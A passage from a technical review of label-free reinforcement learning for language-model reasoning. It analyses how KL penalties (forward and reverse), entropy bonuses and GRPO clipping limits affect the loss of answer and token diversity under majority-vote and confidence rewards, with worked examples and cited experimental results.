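The oscillation could well account for the extra variance, but for the majority reward, a moving reward is not enough to explain why the penalty failed. In the earlier example with three rollouts, A's average reward advantage over B is 2p − 1, where p is the current probability of A. This advantage rises from 0.2 at the start towards 1 as A takes over. It never exceeds 1, so if training settles anywhere, the odds of A there can be at most 1.5 × e^(1/β), the same limit as before. With β = 1 and a fixed reference, the probability of A would settle at about 0.68, which is lower than the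 0.80 that a fixed reward allows. A moving reward can change which answer wins, because a sampled vote can go to B and B can then build up a lead, but it can't push the winner's odds above the limit.

The explanation has more force for confidence rewards. Take the average log-probability reward, and suppose two responses have the same length of n tokens. With a fixed reference, each full update sets

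new log-ratio = reference log-ratio + current log-ratio / (βn)

where the log-ratio compares the probabilities of the two responses. If βn is greater than 1, repeated updates settle, and the final log-ratio is the original one divided by 1 − 1/(βn). For responses of 1,000 tokens and β = 0.005, βn is 5, so a response that began twice as likely as the other ends about 2.4 times as likely. With β = 0.001, βn is 1 and the ratio grows without limit, even though the reference never moves. Here the reward really does outrun the penalty, because each gain in confidence raises the reward for further confidence.

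Both calculations leave out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which weakens a KL term further as outputs narrow. They also assume that each response can change independently, while a real model changes all of them through the same parameters. Still, for the majority reward, the size of the coefficient is enough to explain why the penalty didn't stop the narrowing. The only value that He and colleagues name is 0.005, and a fixed-reference penalty of that size would not have preserved the minority answers even if the reward had stayed fixed. Their experiment is good evidence that the coefficients in common use are too small, but it provides little evidence about values near 0.5.

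### Does the direction of the divergence matter?

KL divergence is not symmetric, so there are two ways to measure the distance between policy and reference. Reverse KL, the usual choice and the one used in all the calculations so far, averages log(policy / reference) over the policy's responses. Forward KL averages log(reference / policy) over the reference's responses, and it penalizes a vanishing answer much more heavily. When B's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.01, reverse KL is 0.46 and forward KL is 1.18. At 0.0001, reverse KL is still only 0.51, but forward KL is 3.01 and keeps growing as B disappears.

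For this reason textbooks call reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering", and several researchers have proposed forward KL as a fix for collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that these labels are misleading for language models. The contrast comes from fitting a distribution that is too simple for its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. Reverse KL then settles on one peak, while forward KL spreads out to cover both. A language model is flexible enough to match a target with two peaks under either measure, so the outcome depends on whether the target has two peaks. That is determined by the reward, the reference model and β together.

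With a forward KL penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues show, the best policy gives a response the probability

β × (reference probability) / (Λ − r)

where r is the response's reward and Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applied to the two answers, this gives the following final probabilities for B:

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
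| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.07 |
| 0.005 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0.002 |

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the strength of the penalty matters more than its direction. That seems right for the probability of A, which exceeds 99.7% in either direction at β = 0.005. But the direction affects how much probability B keeps. Forward KL leaves B with a probability of 0.002, so a set of 1,024 responses would include B 87% of the time, and pass@k could be preserved for very large k. A group of eight rollouts would include B less than 2% of the time, so B would seldom appear in training. The protection therefore depends on sampling responses from the reference as well as from the policy. It also isn't always obvious which direction a program uses, and GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have estimated forward KL by accident.

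Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for strategies, meaning groups of responses that tend to gain or lose probability together. They prove that the optimum puts nearly all its probability on one strategy once the difference in reward between the best two is large enough relative to β. The result holds for reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each distribution with the average of the two. For forward KL, they prove that the total probability of all other strategies is at most β times their total probability under the reference model, divided by the difference in reward. In the two-answer example, this bound is 0.005 × 0.40 / 1, or 0.002, which matches the table. The theorem shows that any of these penalties can be too weak, but not that a strong one would fail.

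The experiments that compare forward and reverse KL use correct labels, and their results conflict. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, found that pass@k fell both with reverse KL and with no KL term, and that the trained models solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before. Models trained with forward KL or JS divergence did better on both pass@1 and pass@k. The models trained with forward KL also produced several styles of solution, while those trained with reverse KL produced one.

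Their method also changes which problems get the divergence term. Before training, they sample responses from the original model and sort the problems by how often it succeeds. The term applies only to problems the model almost always solves, and it is computed on the stored responses. In effect, the model trains on solutions it already had. This extra training may explain as much of the gain as forward KL does, and sorting the problems requires labels. Without labels, they could be sorted only by how often the responses agree, and the model would then train on confident mistakes along with correct solutions.

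*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports higher accuracy with reverse KL than with forward KL for mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. Li and colleagues saw better pass@1 with forward KL, possibly because their method drops the divergence term on hard problems, where they expect it to restrict the search for better solutions.

Huang and colleagues also trained models with labels and added either a KL or a JS penalty to GRPO. Both versions eventually collapsed in long runs on competition mathematics. The KL penalty barely changed Qwen3-4B's reported accuracy, which was 43.3% on AIME 2026 with or without it and 82.2% against 81.6% on MATH-500.

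Another approach is to change the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the reference model restricted to correct responses, a target that keeps all correct solutions in their original proportions. It also reviews work in which measures closer to forward KL matched such a target with more diversity. However, true forward KL requires samples from the target, which are not available in advance. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) avoids this problem by building a small target distribution over each group of rollouts and training the policy to match it. GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward. Among responses that score above a threshold, they give higher rewards to those the reference model rarely produces, by just enough to make all of them equally likely at the optimum.

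When a majority reward replaces labels, all these targets favor responses that end in the majority answer. A policy that matched such a target perfectly might therefore keep many lines of reasoning that lead to A and still lose B. These methods can preserve reasoning diversity in label-free training, but preserving answer diversity requires another method.

### What a stronger anchor costs

If common coefficients are too small, the obvious step is to raise them. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) tests this, again with correct answers available. Its benchmark contains tasks with many valid solutions, such as colouring a graph, and each task has a program that checks a response and identifies which solution it contains. The paper measures diversity as the chance that two correct responses to a problem contain different solutions.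 This is 0 if all correct responses contain the same solution and 0.5 if they divide evenly between two. Unlike pass@k, it doesn't rise just because the model is right more often.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with a range of KL coefficients, using the initial model as the reference. As β increased, the model kept more of its diversity, but its pass@8 fell. They also tried a method that stores one verified example of each solution the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally. On average over three kinds of task, a KL penalty strong enough to match that method's diversity gave a lower pass@8. The penalty did better on Python programming and on a constrained planning task, where the initial model already produced a wide range of solutions for the penalty to preserve.

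Pass@8 depends on how often the model is right as well as on how varied its answers are. A strong KL penalty keeps a weak model close to its initial success rate, as in the example of the correct answer that started at 1%, which can explain why more diversity came with a lower pass@8.

In label-free training, by contrast, the KL penalty would lower performance a little on problems where the majority vote is right and preserve much more on those where it is wrong. In the two-answer problem with β = 0.558, if A is correct, pass@1 stops at 90% when it could have approached 100%. If B is correct, pass@1 falls to 10% instead of zero, and pass@16 stays at 81%.

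The penalty would be larger than this for a real model, because it applies to the whole response and not just to the answer. Suppose training slightly changes the wording of a 1,000-token solution, so that each token diverges from the reference by 0.01 on average, for a total divergence of 10. With β = 0.005 the penalty is 0.05, which a majority reward easily outweighs. With β = 0.558 it is 5.6, over five times the largest possible reward. A coefficient strong enough to preserve two answers would therefore also penalize almost any change in how the model reasons, including useful ones such as learning to finish within the length limit.

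## What does an entropy bonus do when the reward itself favours certainty?

An entropy bonus encourages variety without a reference model, so it does not penalize the policy merely for reasoning in a new way. The usual version works on tokens. The training program maximises

expected reward + λ × average of H(pₜ)

where H(pₜ) is the token entropy defined earlier, the average runs over the tokens of the rollouts, and λ sets the strength of the bonus. With a confidence reward, the bonus adds back the uncertainty that the reward removes. A majority reward doesn't contradict the bonus so directly, but the policy can earn the bonus while giving only one answer.

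### How the bonus changes a distribution

A model gives every token v a score z(v), called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Following the derivation in *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026), the gradient of the entropy with respect to one logit is

∂H/∂z(v) = −p(v) × (log p(v) + H)

The quantity −log p(v) is large for improbable tokens, and the entropy H is its average over the distribution. The bonus lowers a token's logit if −log p(v) is below that average and raises it if it is above. For probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17, and its gradient with respect to the logits is −0.13 for the first token and +0.04 for each of the others. Because this gradient depends only on the probabilities, the bonus has the same effect on the logits of a promising alternative step and a typing error if they are equally probable.

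### When the reward is minus entropy

EM-RL's token version rewards a rollout with −Σₜ H(pₜ). If the bonus uses the same sum, the whole objective becomes

−(1 − λ) × expected value of Σₜ H(pₜ)

When the reward is negative entropy, adding an entropy bonus with weight λ multiplies the reward by 1 − λ. The result still favours certainty when λ is below 1, is zero when λ is 1, and favours uncertainty when λ is above 1. No value of λ makes a moderate amount of entropy the best outcome. If the program added the bonus to the reward before GRPO's normalisation, dividing by the standard deviation would remove the size of 1 − λ and leave only its sign. Every λ below 1 would then give the same advantages as no bonus, and every λ above 1 would reverse them.

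In practice the program usually adds the bonus to the loss, and the gradients of the two terms then differ. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes EM-RL as a form of REINFORCE, which multiplies each rollout's reward by the gradient of its log-probability and treats the reward itself as a constant. The theory of Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, likewise holds the reward fixed during differentiation. But the program differentiates the bonus directly. The full gradient of the expected entropy has two parts:

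E[(Σₜ H(pₜ)) × ∇ log π(y)] + E[Σₜ ∇H(pₜ)]

where π(y) is the probability of the whole response y. The first part changes which responses the model tends to write, and the second changes how spread out its choices are at each point along the way. The reward supplies the first part with a minus sign, and the bonus supplies λ times the second. They have no reason to cancel at λ = 1.

The difference is clearest when the response is a single token. The model computes that token's distribution from the prompt alone, so every rollout of the prompt has the same entropy, the same reward and an advantage of zero. The entropy reward therefore has no effect, while an entropy bonus with any positive weight λ flattens the distribution.

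With two tokens, the reward does have an effect. Suppose the first token is A or B, and the entropy of the second is 0.1 after A and 0.6 after B. The reward makes A more likely because the second token is more certain after it. The bonus raises the entropy of the second token in both cases, which can eventually remove the difference that made A preferable. Until then, GRPO keeps favouring A strongly, because its normalisation gives a small difference in reward the same advantages as a large one.

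An entropy bonus can exactly cancel the objective of EM-FT, a fine-tuning method that Agarwal and colleagues tested alongside EM-RL. EM-FT minimises token entropy on the model's own outputs by differentiating it directly, so a bonus of equal weight would leave no gradient.

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced the RENT reward in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. Their published settings include a KL coefficient of 0.001 but no entropy bonus. They also found that confidence near the end of a response correlates with accuracy much better than confidence near the beginning. A method could therefore reward certainty late in the response and apply an entropy bonus only to the early tokens, so that the reward and the bonus would conflict less.

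*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that sampling rollouts at a higher temperature, which flattens the token probabilities, did not help on programming tasks. With a token-entropy reward, runs at temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 all ended in severely shortened responses, with accuracy between 11.7% and 12.8%. Adding a KL penalty changed the collapse from maximum-length responses to very short ones, but did not improve the final accuracy.

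### Many wordings, one answer

With a majority reward, token entropy mostly measures variation in wording rather than in final answers. Suppose two models write 100-token solutions to the same problem. The first samples one of two equally likely synonyms at ten positions, is deterministic everywhere else, and always ends in 42. The second has one uncertain choice, between a method that leads to 42 and one that leads to 36.

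| | Possible texts | Average token entropy | Answer entropy | Average reward if 42 is the pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten choices of synonym | 1,024 | 0.069 | 0 | 1 |
| One choice of method | 2 | 0.007 | 0.69 | 0.5 |

The first model has ten times the token entropy but no answer diversity. With λ = 0.001, keeping the second answer adds a bonus of about 0.000007 but lowers the reward by 0.5. One more choice between synonyms adds the same bonus without lowering the reward. Training can therefore increase the bonus by varying only the wording while the majority reward removes the second answer, so a token entropy bonus is a weak guard against collapse.

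Measurements on real models show the same mismatch. In ProRL and DAPO-32B, two of the models that Wu and colleagues examined, token entropy rose while answer entropy fell. Token entropy can also be low while diversity is high. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) compared several methods on question answering, and GRPO had the lowest token entropy but the highest pass@16 and the most functional diversity. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a model whose token entropy collapsed while its entropy over reasoning strategies stayed high, because most tokens in a solution are routine and become predictable anyway.

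An entropy bonus can target answers directly. Hwang and Hwang derive how strong such a bonus must be. Ding proposes one based on answer probabilities averaged over many problems.

### When the bonus produces noise

Making a token bonus stronger causes a different failure. Experiments that trained with correct labels found a narrow usable range. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy exploded at step 40 with a coefficient λ of 0.005, but not with 0.001. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025), accuracy dropped suddenly and responses grew much longer on both datasets when the coefficient was 0.1, although smaller increases in the coefficient had helped on the harder dataset.

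The right entropy coefficient, λ, also depends on the data. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes two runs with identical settings and λ = 0.001, in which entropy fell steadily on one dataset and rose steadily on the other. The Skywork team therefore adjusted the coefficient during training to keep entropy above a target.

A global entropy bonus with λ = 0.001 has worked, so *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, is too strong as a general rule when it concludes that such a bonus has no stable setting. But its explanation, that the bonus applies a fixed force against a pressure that varies over training, fits the majority reward well. In the earlier two-answer example, the average push towards the leading answer nearly doubled and then fell back within three updates.

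Language models are unusually prone to this noise because their vocabularies are so large. *TRE* (2026) notes that, in a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, an entropy bonus moves probability to a long tail of invalid ones. If 100,000 invalid tokens had a probability of only 10⁻⁸ each, together they would hold 0.1% of the probability at every step, and only 37% of 1,000-token responses would avoid them all. At 10⁻⁷ each, almost none would. *TRE* found that a bonus coefficient of 0.0001 gave significant gains at a horizon of 32 steps but no longer helped at 512. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) likewise argues that the misdirected pressure grows with response length and vocabulary size, and shows a bonus flattening a policy to the uniform distribution.

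Training with labels limits the damage, because a response that becomes noise usually gets the answer wrong and loses its reward. A majority reward doesn't penalize noise as long as the rollouts still agree on an answer. Shafayat and colleagues observed near-random text followed by a fixed answer, which would receive the full majority reward and a very large entropy bonus.

An entropy bonus may achieve little even when it does no harm. *DyJR* (2026) added a standard token-level entropy bonus to GRPO with labels, and average accuracy over six benchmarks was 29.7% with the bonus and 29.8% without it. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) proposes calculating the entropy over a smaller set of tokens, which keeps the bonus from making invalid, low-probability tokens more likely.

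### SPINE: updating only the uncertain tokens

Another way to be selective is to raise entropy only at certain positions in the text. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that most tokens in a model's reasoning have low entropy, while a small minority have high entropy, often where the reasoning could branch. Raising entropy only at these "forking tokens" improved accuracy, whereas raising it everywhere disrupts the low-entropy tokens and can lower accuracy.

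*SPINE* (Wu, George and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to TTRL. For each response, it makes a histogram of the token entropies and finds the cut that best separates low entropies from high ones. Tokens above the cut count as forking tokens, and only they contribute to the policy update and the KL penalty. SPINE then penalizes any forking token whose entropy lies outside a band. The top of the band is the median entropy of the response's forking tokens. The bottom is lower by 1.4826 times their median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that outliers barely affect.

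Suppose five forking tokens have entropies of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. The median is 1.2 and the median absolute deviation is 0.3, so the band runs from 0.76 to 1.2. The penalty lowers the entropy of the last two tokens and does not raise the entropy of any token.

In this respect SPINE is nearly the opposite of an entropy bonus. About half of the forking tokens always lie above the median, so the band often pushes entropy down. The band also moves with the policy, so if every entropy halved, the band would halve too and the rule would not restore the old level. Still, on AMC, token entropy under plain TTRL rose, spiked and then collapsed, while under SPINE it stayed controlled. The benefit may come more from damping the spike than from resisting a gradual decline.

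| Model | Benchmarks averaged | TTRL | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | MathVision, SLAKE, MedXpertQA-MM | 25.1% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2025, AMC, MATH-500, GPQA | 39.6% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | The same four and MMLU | 52.9% | 58.0% |

Both parts of the method seem to contribute. Averaged over MathVision, AIME 2025 and AMC, TTRL scored 35.3%. Selecting tokens raised this to 38.6%, and adding the band raised it to 42.2%. But some individual gains are fragile. Qwen3-1.7B's rise from 26.7% to 36.7% on AIME 2025 is only three more problems out of 30, measured with one response per problem and a single random seed.

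All the scores are pass@1 from greedy decoding, so they don't show whether SPINE preserves correct minority answers. The SPINE paper acknowledges that when the consensus is consistently wrong, controlling entropy can stabilise training but gives no signal towards the right answer.

### ETTRL: branching at uncertain tokens

In *ETTRL*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) use token entropy to decide where to sample. They generate 12 complete responses, find the two most uncertain tokens in each, and generate two new continuations from each of those points, which gives 12 × (1 + 2 × 2) = 60 rollouts for the vote. They expect the 60 rollouts to need about 60% of the tokens that independent sampling would, because the continuations reuse the text before the branch.

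This saving makes the rollouts less independent, since an early mistake can pass to all five that share a beginning. *ECHO* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the branching concentrates on a few responses with long uncertain stretches. Its method prunes branches whose confidence stays low.

The other half of ETTRL changes the advantages. One version multiplies a response's advantage by

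1 + (average entropy of the group − entropy of the response) / average entropy of the group

and limits the adjustment to 20% either way. If two rollouts with the majority answer both have an advantage of 0.77, the one with entropy 10% below average gets 0.85 and the one 10% above gets 0.69. Liu and colleagues describe this as a way to sustain exploration by reducing early overconfidence. It does weaken updates from uncertain responses, but among responses with the majority answer it favours the most confident, as a confidence reward would.

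A simpler version limits every advantage to between −2 and 2. This reduces the large positive advantages that a small majority gets early in training. It also protects rare answers a little, because a single differing rollout in a group of 32 gets an advantage of −2 instead of −5.57.

| Average over AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 | TTRL | Branching | Entropy-scaled advantages | Limited advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
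| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.9% | 49.6% | 49.3% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 40.9% | 42.3% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.3% | 37.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |

Branching lowered some scores even though the averages rose. It raised Llama-3.1-8B from 10.0% to 16.9% on AIME 2024, which Liu and colleagues present as a relative gain of nearly 70%, but lowered it from 63.7% to 59.5% on MATH-500. They report only pass@1 and warn that branching at too high a temperature makes training collapse. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIMBRE* that ETTRL and SPINE both keep the majority-vote pseudo-label, so each can still train towards a wrong answer.

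### EMPO: leaving out some prompts

EMPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, measures entropy over answers instead of tokens. It rewards each rollout by the share of rollouts with the same meaning, and it trains on a prompt only if the entropy of those shares lies between two thresholds. The upper threshold excludes prompts whose answers are so scattered that the most common one is unreliable. The lower threshold is meant to prevent overconfidence and maintain diversity.

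How much diversity the lower entropy threshold protects depends on its value. For mathematics, EMPO samples seven rollouts per prompt. If all seven agree, the entropy is 0, but the advantages are also zero, so excluding the prompt changes nothing. The next lowest entropy is 0.41, for a split of six to one. A threshold below 0.41 would therefore have no effect, while one just above it would exclude prompts with this split, so the single differing rollout would not receive an advantage of −2.45. Training on other prompts can still change the model's answers to an excluded prompt.

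Zhang and colleagues compared EMPO with GRPO trained on labels, not with TTRL. On five mathematics benchmarks, EMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average from 30.7% to 48.1%, while GRPO raised it to 46.8%. The two methods were level on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, EMPO raised Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1%, while GRPO raised it to 54.5%. These figures are for the whole method, so they don't isolate the filter's effect.

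On the Minerva Math and OMNI benchmarks, EMPO and GRPO both had higher pass@k than the base model with up to 16 or 32 attempts per problem. With many more attempts, the base model caught up and sometimes overtook them, so the filter did not give EMPO a lasting advantage in coverage.

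## How do clipping choices change diversity?

Clipping is a standard part of GRPO, unlike KL penalties and entropy bonuses, which are optional additions to the objective. It keeps one batch of rollouts from changing the policy too much, but it also changes entropy, even when the rewards are random. Some of the loss of diversity in label-free training may therefore come from clipping rather than from the votes.

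### The two limits

GRPO programs often sample a large batch of rollouts and then make several updates with it. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that produced the rollouts. For each token, the program therefore computes a ratio:

ρ = token's probability under the current policy / its probability when the rollout was sampled

For a token with advantage A, the clipped objective is

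min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A)

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. The sign of the advantage decides which limit matters:

- if A is positive, the objective is A × min(ρ, 1 + ε_high)
- if A is negative, the objective is A × max(ρ, 1 − ε_low)

The upper limit applies only to tokens with a positive advantage, which the update makes more likely, and the lower limit only to tokens with a negative advantage, which it makes less likely. A token contributes no gradient once it passes its limit. ε is usually 0.2 for both limits.

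| Probability at sampling | Stops falling at (limit 0.8) | Stops gaining at (limit 1.2) | Stops gaining at (limit 1.28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.0128 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.96 | no effective limit |

With an upper limit of 1.2, the rare token can gain only 0.002 from one batch, while the common one can gain 0.16. Updates to other tokens can still move a token past its limit, and the next batch starts from the new probabilities. If every batch took the rare token exactly to its limit, it would need 13 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.1 with a limit of 1.2, and 10 batches with 1.28.

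### DAPO's higher upper limit

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced the practice of raising only the upper clipping limit. In the team's first GRPO runs, which used correct labels, entropy dropped quickly and the responses in some groups became nearly identical. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, so the limit mostly restricted unlikely tokens.

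The DAPO team raised the upper clipping limit to 1.28, a change they call Clip-Higher, and entropy stayed higher. They left the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero. On AIME 2024, adding Clip-Higher raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 36% to 38%, a small part of the full method's improvement from 30% to 50%. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also found that the higher limit reduced the loss of entropy in training with labels.

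It is less clear whether the higher clipping limit keeps answers varied. Wu and colleagues measured a large drop in answer entropy in DAPO-32B, which was trained with the higher limit, although the drop might have been larger with the usual limit.

### Why both limits act on rare tokens

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains why the two limits have opposite effects. At most positions in a text, a language model gives one token nearly all the probability. For example, the leading token might have 0.90 while the others share 0.10. If an update raises the leading token to 0.93, its ratio is 1.03, while the others fall to a total of 0.07, a ratio of 0.7. If the leading token instead drops to 0.87, its ratio is 0.97 and the others rise to a ratio of 1.3. In both cases, only the rare tokens cross a limit.

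A rare token below the lower limit gets no further push down from a penalized rollout, which keeps entropy higher than it would otherwise be. A rare token above the upper limit gets no further push up from a rewarded rollout, which keeps entropy lower. For an idealised update known as the natural policy gradient, Park and colleagues derive the change in entropy at one position, to a first approximation, as a constant times

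E[A × s] + E[|A| × s, at the lower limit] − E[A × s, at the upper limit]

Here s = −log p − H, which is positive for tokens that are less probable than average. The second term includes only tokens with a negative advantage whose ratio is below the lower limit, and the third includes only tokens with a positive advantage whose ratio is above the upper limit. If the rewards are random, the advantage does not depend on the token, so the first term averages zero and only the two clipping terms remain.

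The signs of those terms depend on the most probable token having a high enough probability. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, that token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and 92% after 360 steps. As a check, Park and colleagues trained a model with random initial weights, whose token probabilities are nearly uniform. Its entropy varied by less than 0.0001 over 30 epochs, even though they reduced ε to 0.02 so that clipping would occur at all.

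### Entropy under random rewards

In their main test, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded each response with 0 or 1 by coin flip. They sampled eight rollouts per problem and made 16 updates with each batch. With both clipping limits (ε) set to 0.2, entropy fell because the upper limit had the stronger effect. Loosening the upper limit raised entropy, and loosening the lower limit reduced it. Entropy also fell in small Llama and OLMo models with equal limits, and adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 did not remove the clipping effects.

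A second experiment measured how each limit affects a single update, this time with correct labels. Park and colleagues took checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B, made one update, and copied the model and the optimizer's state. They made the next update on each copy with different limits switched on.

| Limits in the second update | Entropy compared with no clipping |
|---|---|
| Lower only | +0.00054 |
| Upper only | −0.00157 |
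| Both | −0.00094 |

These differences are small, but a training run contains hundreds or thousands of updates. The differences also come from a real network and optimizer, so the result doesn't depend only on the simplified theory.

In full training with correct labels, removing the upper limit helped coverage. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each setting and averaged the scores over four mathematics benchmarks:

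| Limits | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both, with ε = 0.2 | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No lower limit | 35.6% | 50.2% |
| No upper limit | 38.2% | 58.5% |

Pass@32 rose most on AIME 2024, from 26.3% to 38.2%. The loss from removing the lower limit is within the variation between runs. Tightening the lower limit is also risky. In tests on a smaller model, entropy exploded whenever ε_low was 0.1, but not when it was 0.15.

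With no upper clipping limit, entropy rose when rewards were random but still fell when they were correct. The correct rewards lowered entropy more than the clipping setting raised it. A majority reward also makes the model more certain, so changing the clipping limits would probably slow the loss of entropy without reversing it.

### Do random rewards improve accuracy through clipping?

If clipping alone can make a model more certain, it might also raise accuracy, as confidence rewards do. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with several rewards and measured the gain in accuracy on MATH-500.

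| Rewarded responses | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those with the majority answer | 27.1 |
| Those with a chosen incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The majority answers came from 64 responses the model gave before training, and they stayed fixed during training. Rewarding matches with these answers improved this model by less than six points more than assigning rewards by coin flip did. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse when trained with random rewards or with rewards for incorrect answers.

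*Spurious Rewards*, in its later version, attributes the effect to a bias in GRPO that amplifies behaviour the model already prefers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes solutions in a style resembling Python code, without running any code. Responses in this style were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training raised the share of code-style responses from 65% to about 90% or more. That shift can't explain the whole gain, because even moving from 65% to 100% code-style responses would have added only about 11.5 points if accuracy within each style had stayed the same.

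Later work disputes the role of clipping. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained the same model with random rewards and found that accuracy stayed flat under RLOO, which has no clipping, but changed considerably under GRPO, rising with one random seed and falling with another. When choosing between two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards the one that was initially more likely. Oertell and colleagues suspect that shortcuts such as clipping and normalisation cause these effects. Normalisation alone is unlikely to explain the changes under random rewards, because every rollout then has an expected advantage of zero.

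Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping lowers entropy but do not agree that it produces the gains. In their runs with random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, yet accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from the upper limit. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because the unclipped part is random and tends to cancel out over many updates, while a small consistent bias can build up.

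Chen and colleagues suggest that random rewards do less damage to stronger models, whose responses are mostly correct. Without clipping, a distilled Llama model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded at around step 150. Their argument explains why a strong model might be harmed less, but it doesn't explain why the model would improve, because random rewards give correct responses no net advantage on average, however many there are.

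Some of the gains may not reflect better reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that Qwen had seen many of them before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found steady gains only with accurate rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores and argue that a gain in reasoning should at least beat a prompt with worked examples, which requires no training. *Checking the Checkers* considers the dispute unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Clipping's effect on entropy is better supported, since Park and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found it when they switched clipping on and off.

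### What the limits do to a majority vote

With a majority reward, only rollouts that end in the majority answer get a positive advantage. Raising the upper clipping limit therefore lets rare tokens in those rollouts gain more probability, such as an unusual first step that still leads to the majority answer. This can preserve reasoning diversity, but it does not directly make minority answers more likely.

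Raising the upper clipping limit can even speed up the loss of the minority answer. Suppose a single token decides between two methods. The token for the method that leads to 42 has probability 0.60, and the token for the one that leads to 36 has probability 0.40. If 42 wins the vote, an upper limit of 1.2 lets one batch raise the first token's probability to 0.72, leaving 0.28 for the second. A limit of 1.28 lets it reach about 0.77, leaving 0.23. The lower limit stops penalized rollouts from pushing the second token below 0.32, but rewarded rollouts can still push it lower by raising the first token's probability.

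The effect of clipping also depends on what else the reward includes. EVOL-RL, a label-free method that adds a reward for novel reasoning, had lower pass@16 when the upper clipping limit was not raised, perhaps because the tighter limit restricted updates to rare tokens in the novel rollouts.

### When clipping does nothing

At the first update on a batch, the current policy is the one that produced the rollouts, so every ratio is 1 and neither limit has any effect. *DAPO*'s settings divide each batch among 16 updates, so the limits can take effect only in the last 15. If a program makes only one update with the whole batch before sampling new rollouts, the choice of limits makes no difference. The number of updates per batch depends on the mini-batch size, which He and colleagues found to affect collapse in label-free training.

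Entropy can still fall without clipping, as Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. Suppose a random update is equally likely to move an answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.50 or to 0.70. The average probability stays at 0.60, but entropy falls from 0.673 to an average of 0.652. Huang and colleagues prove that such noise lowers expected entropy when the entropy curve bends downward along every possible update.

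Chen and colleagues calculate that, for a choice between two options, unclipped random updates reduce entropy on average when the more likely option has a probability below 0.824 and increase it when the probability is higher. Language models are very confident about most tokens, so this is consistent with the rise in entropy in their unclipped runs.

Clipping and sampling noise can both change entropy even when the reward carries no information. A researcher could separate these effects from those of voting by repeating a label-free run with random rewards, keeping the clipping limits and the number of updates per batch the same.

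## Can training reward pass@k when no correct answers are available?

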